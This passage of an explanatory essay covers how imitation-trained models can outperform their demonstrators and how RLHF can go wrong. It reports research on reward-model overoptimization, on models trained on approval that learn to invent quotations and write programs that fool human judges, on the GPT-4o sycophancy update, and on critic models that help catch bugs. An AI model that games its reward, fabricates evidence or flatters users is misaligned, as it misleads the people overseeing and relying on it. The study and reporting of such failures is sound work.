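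Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 70% on a test split equally between the two fields. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, a faithful imitator scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% in both fields. It beats both demonstrators at temperature 1, because the better-informed person is more likely to have written any given answer. The earlier proof ruled this out by assuming that everyone contributes equally to every question.

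For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence in this setting requires

average over questions x of [r_a(x) − r_b(x)] · [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] > 0.

Here r_a(x) is a's expected score on question x, and g(a|x) is the probability that an answer to x in the data came from a. The demonstrators must, on balance, write more answers where they are better. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better in both fields and wrote more in both, the condition would hold, but the cryptographer's answers would still lower the imitator's score below the lawyer's.

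People don't always write most about what they know best. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) gives the example of astrology, where a model that imitates the people who write about the subject will answer like an astrologer. He suggests that conspiracy theories and some political topics may have the same problem. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote 80% of the answers in the other's field, a model imitating them would score only 58%.

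Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. They copied its structure from real data but made up the names, so the facts could not have appeared in any model's pretraining. Simulated demonstrators wrote paragraphs about this world. When a demonstrator did not know a fact, the researchers replaced one of the names in that fact with another of the same type, such as one country with another. They tested the models by having them fill in the final name in true facts.

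In the denoising experiment, 100 demonstrators each knew a random 20% of the facts. After training on their paragraphs, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, scored over 80% when it always chose its most likely answer, but close to 20% at temperature 1. As with the mislabelled digits, the right answer was usually still the most common because the wrong ones varied. But on yes-or-no questions, a group that was right only 20% of the time would vote for the wrong answer.

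The number of demonstrators matters because each one repeats her own false beliefs in every paragraph. Her errors are systematic, so more of her writing would not help. Errors become random only across a group whose members hold different false beliefs. The researchers made the false beliefs independent by design, so the experiment shows that a language model can take a vote among such demonstrators, but not how often real writers' errors are independent.

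The selection experiment divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each demonstrator different strengths. A setting called α controlled how closely they kept to what they knew. A demonstrator who was right about a share s of a subject would write down a fact from it with probability

α · s + (1 − α).

When α was 1, demonstrators who knew nothing about a subject never wrote about it, and when α was 0.8, they wrote down a fifth of the facts that came up. The experiments used values of α from 0.8 to 1 and demonstrators who knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough demonstrators it was nearly perfect at both levels of knowledge.

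The formula also shows that a misconception shared by a few demonstrators could undo this. At α = 0.8, a demonstrator who knows everything about a subject writes down every fact that comes up, and one who knows nothing writes down one in five. Six ignorant demonstrators with the same false belief would therefore write it down more often than the expert writes the correct answer, and a model that chose the most common answer would repeat their mistake.

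### Facts that no one knows together

Skill generalization comes closest to giving an answer that none of the demonstrators could give. One demonstrator may know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another may know that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither can say who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that learned from both might answer correctly.

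Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, on the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts that individual demonstrators knew. They then tested it on questions that combined a fact one demonstrator knew with a fact another knew. The model had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. A shortcut that ignores the first fact scores about 20%. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%, while rewording the combined facts made no difference.

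Letting the model name the intermediate place before answering raised accuracy above 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns generalization into selection, because some demonstrator knows the answer to each step. A model that writes out the steps can therefore imitate at each one and still reach a conclusion that nobody in the data had reached.

They also offer a theory of when a model will combine facts by itself. A learner could memorise each combined fact separately, or store the single facts and look up two in a row. If it uses whichever method needs less storage, it should switch to the second once the combined facts in its training outnumber the single ones by enough to offset the extra storage needed to chain them. The experiment used 80,000 combined facts and about 54,500 single ones, so the theory predicts that the model should have answered nearly every question, unless chaining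 takes a lot of storage. The model scored 34%, which suggests that real networks do not favour simple solutions in quite this way.

GPT-3 is a possible example among real language models. Cunningham notes that it could answer questions fairly well in Catalan, although its training data contained only about 35 million words of the language. He infers that it could draw on texts in other languages to give answers in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. If so, the model surpassed every Catalan speaker on those questions, but it did so using facts that somebody had already written down.

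### Voting over whole answers

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the chess experiment with a language model trained on text by writers of known ability. Zhang and colleagues tested several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved their scores, but they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text. Lowering the temperature therefore removed some errors, but the test does not show whether the models surpassed those writers.

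*REALM* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning language models on labels from people of unequal skill. It treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess, like the moves of the half-random chess player, and estimates each person's skill during training. This requires knowing who gave each label, but not which labels are right. The assumption of random guesses would not hold if most labellers shared a misconception.

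Other studies replace the low temperature with a vote over whole answers. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that the two methods can give different answers because a low temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model begins its answer in one way 60% of the time and then continues in any of ten equally likely ways, so each of these complete answers has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it begins differently and always gives the same answer. A low temperature makes the first beginning more likely, so the model tends to give one of the 6% answers. Sharpening over whole answers, by raising their probabilities to a power above 1, makes the 40% answer more likely instead.

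*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used this second method on base models, with no further training and no outside signal. On reasoning tasks, the models' single answers were about as good as those of models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. So imitation had already given the base models abilities that ordinary sampling did not show.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that power sampling helps only if the base model is already reasonably good at the task. With one weak model, a more accurate version of the method solved 43.6% of a set of mathematics problems, while a rougher version solved 46.6%. Stronger sharpening also generally lowered pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, because, as in any vote, a correct answer loses if it is rare. But mild sharpening raised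 pass@k, apparently because it brought out correct reasoning that the model would otherwise seldom produce.

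## Summaries trained on human comparisons, and the limits of a reward model

Two chess models outplayed the players they had learned to imitate by always picking the most likely move, but the same approach did not surpass human writers at summarizing internet posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to imitate human-written summaries, then sampled from them at a temperature of 0. People preferred one such model's summaries to the human ones only 43% of the time. They preferred those of a model a tenth of its size, also fine-tuned on human comparisons, 61% of the time. This became a founding case for RLHF because comparisons had helped a model surpass the people it first learned to imitate.

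### The comparisons and the reward model

People who write long posts on Reddit often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, more than half of them from a single forum about relationships. They first fine-tuned models to imitate these summaries, so the posters were the demonstrators.

They then hired labellers to compare two summaries of the same post and mark which was better and how sure they were. Before reading the post, the labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because a reader who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. Some pairs included the poster's own summary, and others came entirely from models, including models already trained on earlier batches of comparisons. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

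Each reward model began as a copy of a model trained on the posters' summaries, with a new output layer that gives a single score to a post and its summary. Training minimised the average of

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

This turns the Bradley–Terry assumption into a penalty for wrong predictions. If the preferred summary leads by 2 points, the penalty is 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the penalty is 2.13. The language model then wrote summaries of its own, and reinforcement learning trained it to maximise

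r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model it started from. The second term penalises the model for moving away from π₀. At β = 0.05, the value in the main experiments, a summary that π is 22,000 times more likely to write than π₀ loses half a point of reward. The penalty discourages the model from always writing the same kind of summary, and from writing text unlike anything the reward model has seen.

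### Better than the posters

A larger model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. People preferred its summaries to the posters' about 70% of the time. Its summaries were longer, which helped because they could include more, but adjusting for length only reduced the figure to about 65%. In a separate test, labellers scored summaries out of seven and gave full marks to 45% of this model's summaries, 23% of the posters' and 20% of those by a model of the same size that had only imitated the posters. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

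The posters did not set a very high standard, though. They were ordinary users adding a line or two to their own posts, and fewer than a quarter of their summaries got full marks. The human-written summaries in a standard collection of news articles were even weaker. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article, so a model that imitated the summaries perfectly would have lost to a program that copied those sentences. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences, and found that 13 of the human summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. They think the summaries were originally highlights, often for readers who had already seen the headline.

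OpenAI, where Stiennon and colleagues worked, then applied the method to many more tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human comparisons to follow instructions. Labellers found its answers more appropriate than GPT-3's, and it followed explicit constraints more reliably.

### Choosing is easier than writing

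The generation–verification gap explains how comparisons could help. Suppose a model writes an excellent summary one time in ten, and the labellers could not do better themselves. If they can recognise an excellent summary, they will find one among 16 drafts 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Training can then make such summaries the norm. A labeller who picks the excellent summary over an ordinary one only 75% of the time gives a weaker signal, but random mistakes average out over thousands of choices.

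Summaries suit this method because the labeller can check them against the post. In other tasks, people may approve wrong answers that they can't check. Even with summaries, similar labellers supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, so the experiment can't show that a model went beyond what they could recognise. It also doesn't show that the models wrote better summaries than the labellers could have, because the researchers didn't collect summaries written by the labellers.

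The experiment does show that comparisons remained informative after the model began writing better summaries than the posters. By then, resemblance to the posters' summaries no longer indicated quality. ROUGE, a common automatic metric, scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one, in this case the poster's. On pairs of summaries from models that had only imitated the posters, ROUGE matched the labellers' preferences about 57% of the time. On pairs from models trained with feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward model matched them 62% of the time.

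Developers may be able to measure this gap before training. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposes comparing how well a model produces answers, tells good ones from bad ones, and points out flaws. The paper suggests that the differences between these abilities indicate how good the training signal for a task is.

### How far the labellers agreed

On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement was random error, since taking the majority choice of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on comparisons with enough labels. When researchers discussed comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that many disagreements came from someone overlooking something in the post, although some researchers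 may have given way.

As in the experiment with mislabelled digits, labels with many mistakes were still useful. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing comparisons the labellers were unsure about made the reward model worse, and that removing labels from the less reliable labellers did not help. They usually collected one label per comparison because they preferred to spend the money on more comparisons.

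In an earlier project involving some of the same researchers, labellers systematically favoured summaries that copied sentences from the original text, so the model learned to copy. The labellers rated its summaries as good, but the researchers found them fairly poor. For the Reddit summaries, the researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who did worst.

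Random error may also grow as a model improves. Labellers agreed with each other 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from the larger model before it trained on feedback, and about 60% of the time afterwards, give or take about six points. If independent random errors explain all the disagreement, each label went from being right 82% of the time to 73%, and settling a comparison to the same level of confidence would take two to three times as many labels. More labels can make up for this error, so it doesn't limit how far the model can improve unless the labellers can no longer tell the summaries apart at all.

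### When higher scores meant worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when a model trains too hard against its reward model. They used an earlier version of the reward model to train a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting point. People liked the summaries more after light training. With heavier training, people liked them less, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

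One post was by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, and the most heavily trained model began its summary with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of other posts used the same odd phrases and ended with runs of question marks and pleas for help. They still gave the gist of each post, but no labeller would have mistaken them for good writing. The reward model had learned from comparisons between fairly ordinary summaries, and its scores were a poor guide to text of this kind. This limited the model, rather than the labellers' ability to recognise good summaries.

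The final reward models had milder faults of the same type. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only about 65% of the time, whereas other people preferred it about 76% of the time. In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. The smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher about two-thirds of the time, probably because so many of its training posts asked for advice. The larger one did so only about a quarter of the time.

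### Measuring the turning point

Measuring this decline precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used it to compare pairs of answers to the same written instruction, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised answers against a smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

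The gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as better, so its labels had no noise. Any decline in the gold score therefore came from what the small reward model had failed to learn, not from mistakes by the evaluator.

The researchers optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far each method moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

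KL = average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y that the new model writes.

It is zero if nothing has changed. If the new model writes only the half of its answers that score highest, each with twice its old probability, the KL is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues then defined d as the square root of the KL and found that these formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the starting model:

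best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the true score rises at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model becomes misleading as the outputs change. For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the score has its maximum of α²/4β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

| Distance d | KL | Answers sampled, n | True score R |
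|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers gives a result no better than choosing from six, although the reward model's score would be much higher. With 24 million, the whole gain disappears.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the score reaches its maximum of βd. With the same coefficients, the peak would come at a distance of about 20, with a score of about 5. This doesn't make reinforcement learning five times as good, because Gao and colleagues fitted separate coefficients for the two methods, and reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL for the same improvement. When they plotted the true score against the reward model's score instead of distance, the two methods looked similar, although reinforcement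 learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The formulas are fits to data, not theorems, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right close to zero, where its slope is infinite. But the researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The curves are averages over many questions, and the score on a single question can rise and fall as the number of candidate answers grows. One instruction was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers, a small reward model picked the right one, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model wrongly scored above the sponge, at 0.55. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation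 of their work, because it does not measure the gap between the evaluator's labels and what people actually want.

### Which errors cause the decline

Random error in the reward model cannot by itself produce a peak. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then the expected quality of an answer with score c is

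c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise in the reward model's scores varies as much as answer quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, and the other point is noise. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so the true score would keep rising, but more slowly than the reward model's score.

A decline therefore requires another kind of error, or noise with a different distribution. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to reward models that have learned a rule that holds for ordinary answers but fails for extreme ones. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give high scores to very long ones that nobody wants. This error is systematic, and stronger optimisation selects the answers where it is largest. On this reading, noise lowers α, while errors on unfamiliar answers account for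 most of β.

As reward models grew larger, β fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, and the formula for the peak contains an exponential, so a small drop in β has a large effect. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the best distance from about 20 to about 55 and roughly doubles the maximum score. In the formula for best-of-n, the same change raises the maximum by only a quarter.

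More comparisons also raised the true score and reduced the decline, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but training once on 8,000 helped a good deal, so the reward model was limited by a lack of information rather than training time.

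A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at about the same distance from their starting points. Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping the training earlier and did not raise the best true score, although the researchers warn that other settings might give a different result. They also warn that a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow these curves at all.

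### Fresh comparisons

The peak belongs to one fixed reward model. If the evaluators compare the improved model's outputs and a new reward model learns from these comparisons, training can continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the effect of splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The best distance is then k·exp(α/β − 1), and the maximum score is k times as high as with a single round. This assumes that every round is as productive as the first, which can't hold forever. The result still implies that a model at its peak may be well below the quality its evaluators can recognise. Stiennon and colleagues did roughly this, training four successive versions of their reward model as they collected more comparisons.

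How much a given number of comparisons can achieve is the subject of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). In their theoretical model, the qualities of possible answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, they prove that

expected gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

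where p is the probability that any given answer is relevant to the request at hand. The second term has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so the model can't do better than to pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average.

This bound grows very slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by less than 40%. The bound also suggests how far to optimise, since K should rise only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Noisy labels do not change the bound. With enough well-chosen comparisons, a model can still achieve a gain of the same form, though noise may make it smaller.

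Real reward models can generalise from one answer to similar ones, which the independence assumption rules out. Even so, when Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Since the judge is right by definition, the true score can always rise with more comparisons, but in practice each further gain soon requires far more comparisons than the last.

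### Accurate reward models that teach badly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports an experiment in which the most accurate reward model did not produce the best language model. The researchers took the reward they treated as the truth and squeezed its scores closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly, but a language model trained with it did worse than models trained with less accurate reward models.

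A perfectly accurate reward model can still barely change a language model if it gives good and bad answers nearly the same score. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to write a good answer and a bad one, and trains with a penalty weight β of 0.5. When training has fully converged, the probability of the good answer divided by that of the bad one is e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the good answer's score minus the bad one's. If the good answer scores 1 point higher, the trained model writes it 88% of the time. If it scores only 0.01 points higher, the trained model writes it 50.5% of the time, even though the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly. In this simple case a developer could fix the problem by weakening the penalty, so the limit comes from the training and not from a lack of information in the feedback.

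Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on which answer has the highest score. This may be why *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models' accuracy, predicts their usefulness much better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the test scores were strongly related to the results of best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family, so a developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy alone could choose badly.

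### Weak demonstrations as a rival explanation

Another possible explanation for why feedback takes a model past its demonstrators is that the demonstrations were poor. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, for models trained on other models' judgements. In a common procedure at the time, a model first imitated answers by GPT-3.5 and then trained on comparisons made by GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step often raised the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent by more than ten percentage points.

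The researchers then had GPT-4 write the demonstrations too. A model trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well as, or better than, one trained on GPT-3.5's demonstrations and then on comparisons. Adding GPT-4's comparisons after GPT-4's demonstrations brought little or no further gain. Replacing GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude gave similar results. The test should have favoured training on comparisons, because the same model made the comparisons and judged the final answers. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback had come from using a better model to compare answers than to write the demonstrations.

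Sharma and colleagues suggest a reason and illustrate it with a simulated choice among 100 actions. A strong demonstrator usually picks actions near the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student picks actions near the 40th. A perfect evaluator then gives the student 500,000 comparisons between pairs of its own actions. The student improves, but it remains worse than one that just imitates the demonstrator, because it rarely tries a good action and so has few to learn from.

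The base model mattered in their experiments too. Mistral 7B won 71% of its comparisons after training on judgements of its own answers, and 69% after training on judgements of answers by Llama 7B, a weaker model. Llama 7B won 48% and 45% with the same two sets. Switching the feedback changed each model's win rate by only two or three percentage points, so most of the gap between the models came from what each had learned before this training.

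The same doubt applies to the Reddit summaries. A fair test would have required paying the labellers to spend as many hours writing careful summaries as they spent comparing summaries, and then training a model on what they wrote. Stiennon and colleagues say this would have been too expensive. Their experiment therefore shows that comparisons can beat casual demonstrations, but leaves open whether they would beat careful ones.

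Sharma and colleagues do not think their result carries over directly to people. Someone who has to write hundreds of answers may put little effort into each, and may not know enough to write a good one, but can still prefer a detailed, well-informed answer when shown one. Comparing answers is usually less work for a person than writing them, but it can be more work for a language model, which has to read two answers before judging them. There is also some evidence that models are better at writing answers than at judging them. If GPT-4 can write answers about as good as the best it can recognise, a student model that has already learned to imitate those answers has little to gain from GPT-4's judgements. If this explanation is right, feedback adds most where the generation–verification gap is wide.

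### Alternatives to a single reward model

One response to over-optimisation is to train several reward models and combine their scores, or to take the lowest score as a precaution. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces the damage. As with the votes among chess players, these methods help only against errors the reward models do not share. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may share many errors, and give this as a reason why results with a gold reward model might not carry over to human evaluators.

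Direct preference optimisation, which Sharma and colleagues used, removes the separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. This is simpler and takes less computation, but it doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which the quality of a model's answers also rose and then fell under direct training. With or without a reward model, the comparisons cover only some of the answers that a model might write. If a program can check the result of a task, developers can replace the comparisons with a pass or fail, though such checks can be noisy too.

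## Human judges who are misled, and judges helped by models

Some answers, unlike summaries of Reddit posts, take much longer to check than anyone will spend on them. Training on human approval can then make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks where they knew the right answers and the judges did not.

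### Higher approval, same accuracy

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset, for which several people with no time limit had settled the right answers. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the puzzle's tests, about 34 on average.

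Both models had 7 billion parameters and had first been trained to imitate good answers. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, using rewards that stood in for human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Those people had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle and 0 if it didn't.

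People then judged the answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

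| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers had become more convincing. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

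On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. To defend one wrong answer about academic publishing, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which judges noticed. Its arguments were more consistent after training.

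The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle was also wrong, passing 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

### Why more judges would not have helped

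Suppose a model can't solve a certain kind of problem. In 80% of its answers it makes an obvious mistake, and judges accept 10% of those answers. In the other 20% it makes a subtle mistake, and judges accept 80% of those. At first, the judges accept 24% of all its answers. If a developer retrains the model to imitate only the accepted answers, two-thirds of its new answers contain the subtle mistake, and the judges accept 57%. After a second round they accept 76%, although they are as competent as they were at the start and the model still hasn't solved any of the problems.

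Adding judges would make this worse. If three people vote on each answer and err independently, they accept the obvious mistake only 3% of the time but the subtle one about 90% of the time. Training then makes the subtle mistake more common, even if the model has no intention to deceive, because it raises the probability of whatever judges approve.

Wen and colleagues' results fit this account. Error rates on the reading task rose for 71% of the judges with one reward model and 76% with the other, and error rates on programming rose for 90%. Training had therefore exploited weaknesses that most judges shared. The programs also passed tests that their judges had just written, so the model had not merely learned to pass the two tests used in training.

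A control experiment shows that the imperfect rewards caused these results, not reinforcement learning itself. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. So the models could have improved with better rewards.

The task-specific reward model was especially handicapped because it was given the question and the argument but not the passage, and it was trained on verdicts from people who hadn't seen the passage either. It could judge whether a quotation sounded right but had no way to check it against the passage. The judges in the final test did have the passage, but they had only three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. People with more time had already established the right answers, so the judges' failure does not show that the questions were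 beyond human ability.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy". OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

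The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback from users, the model's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and said that memory could also do so in some cases. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's user forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation from a few days earlier, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

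The usual checks did not stop the release. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. User trials like this one rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added as a reward, so if users reward flattery, it will look like an improvement in the trial too.

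OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, then restored the previous version of the model. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when other measurements looked good.

We can't tell from this account which change caused the problem. OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. It also said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the problem may have appeared only when the changes were combined. A proper test of just the three changes to feedback, memory and data would compare eight versions of the model, one for each combination of changes made or left out. The incident supports the idea that approval can reward flattery, but Wen and colleagues' experiments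 are better evidence of cause, because they changed one reward at a time and included a control.

Approval is also a poor guide to truth in ordinary conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that models changed people's political opinions more than champion debaters did, and that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

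### Help from a model that looks for mistakes

These failures show the limits of particular judges in particular conditions, and developers can change those conditions. A judge who hasn't found a bug after ten minutes may recognise it at once when somebody points to the line. Her verdict then contains information she couldn't have supplied alone, so the limit on the model's improvement depends on the whole process that produces the feedback, including any tools and advisers.

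The simplest such help is a written critique. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family, which they called CriticGPT, to comment on mistakes in programs. It learned from human judgements, as other models do in RLHF, but with an added first step:

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes it. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
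2. Models write several critiques of the altered program, and the contractor rates them, partly on whether they mention the inserted bug and whether they invent others.
3. The critic trains on these ratings in the usual way, through a reward model.
4. When the critic is in use, a search produces 28 candidate critiques for each program and selects one by adding its reward score to a bonus for each passage it criticises.

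The inserted bugs make the contractor's job easier, because she can tell whether a comment mentions the bug she just inserted even if she can't tell whether a program is correct. When McAleese and colleagues used only unaltered programs, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics were much worse.

The finished critic found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimate that an ordinary version of ChatGPT, without the critic's training, would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to find as many inserted bugs.

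They also tried the critic on ChatGPT's own training data, most of which had nothing to do with programming. They selected answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, and wherever the critic reported a problem, they asked a person to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first group of reviewers saw only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from directing people to the worst answers, which is itself useful to a developer who can't have every answer checked.

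A critic can also mislead people by inventing bugs, which CriticGPT did more often than human reviewers. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. People who used the critic rejected some of its comments, so they reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone. Their reviews were also more thorough than those of people without help. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed and invented bugs would produce the best training data. They also warned that critics might remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and a consistent new bias would be a systematic error in the labels.

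It is less certain whether critiques make people's final verdicts more accurate. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on this and related work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) describes a test in which people had to identify faulty programs without running them. Those who had the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

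### Making answers easier to check

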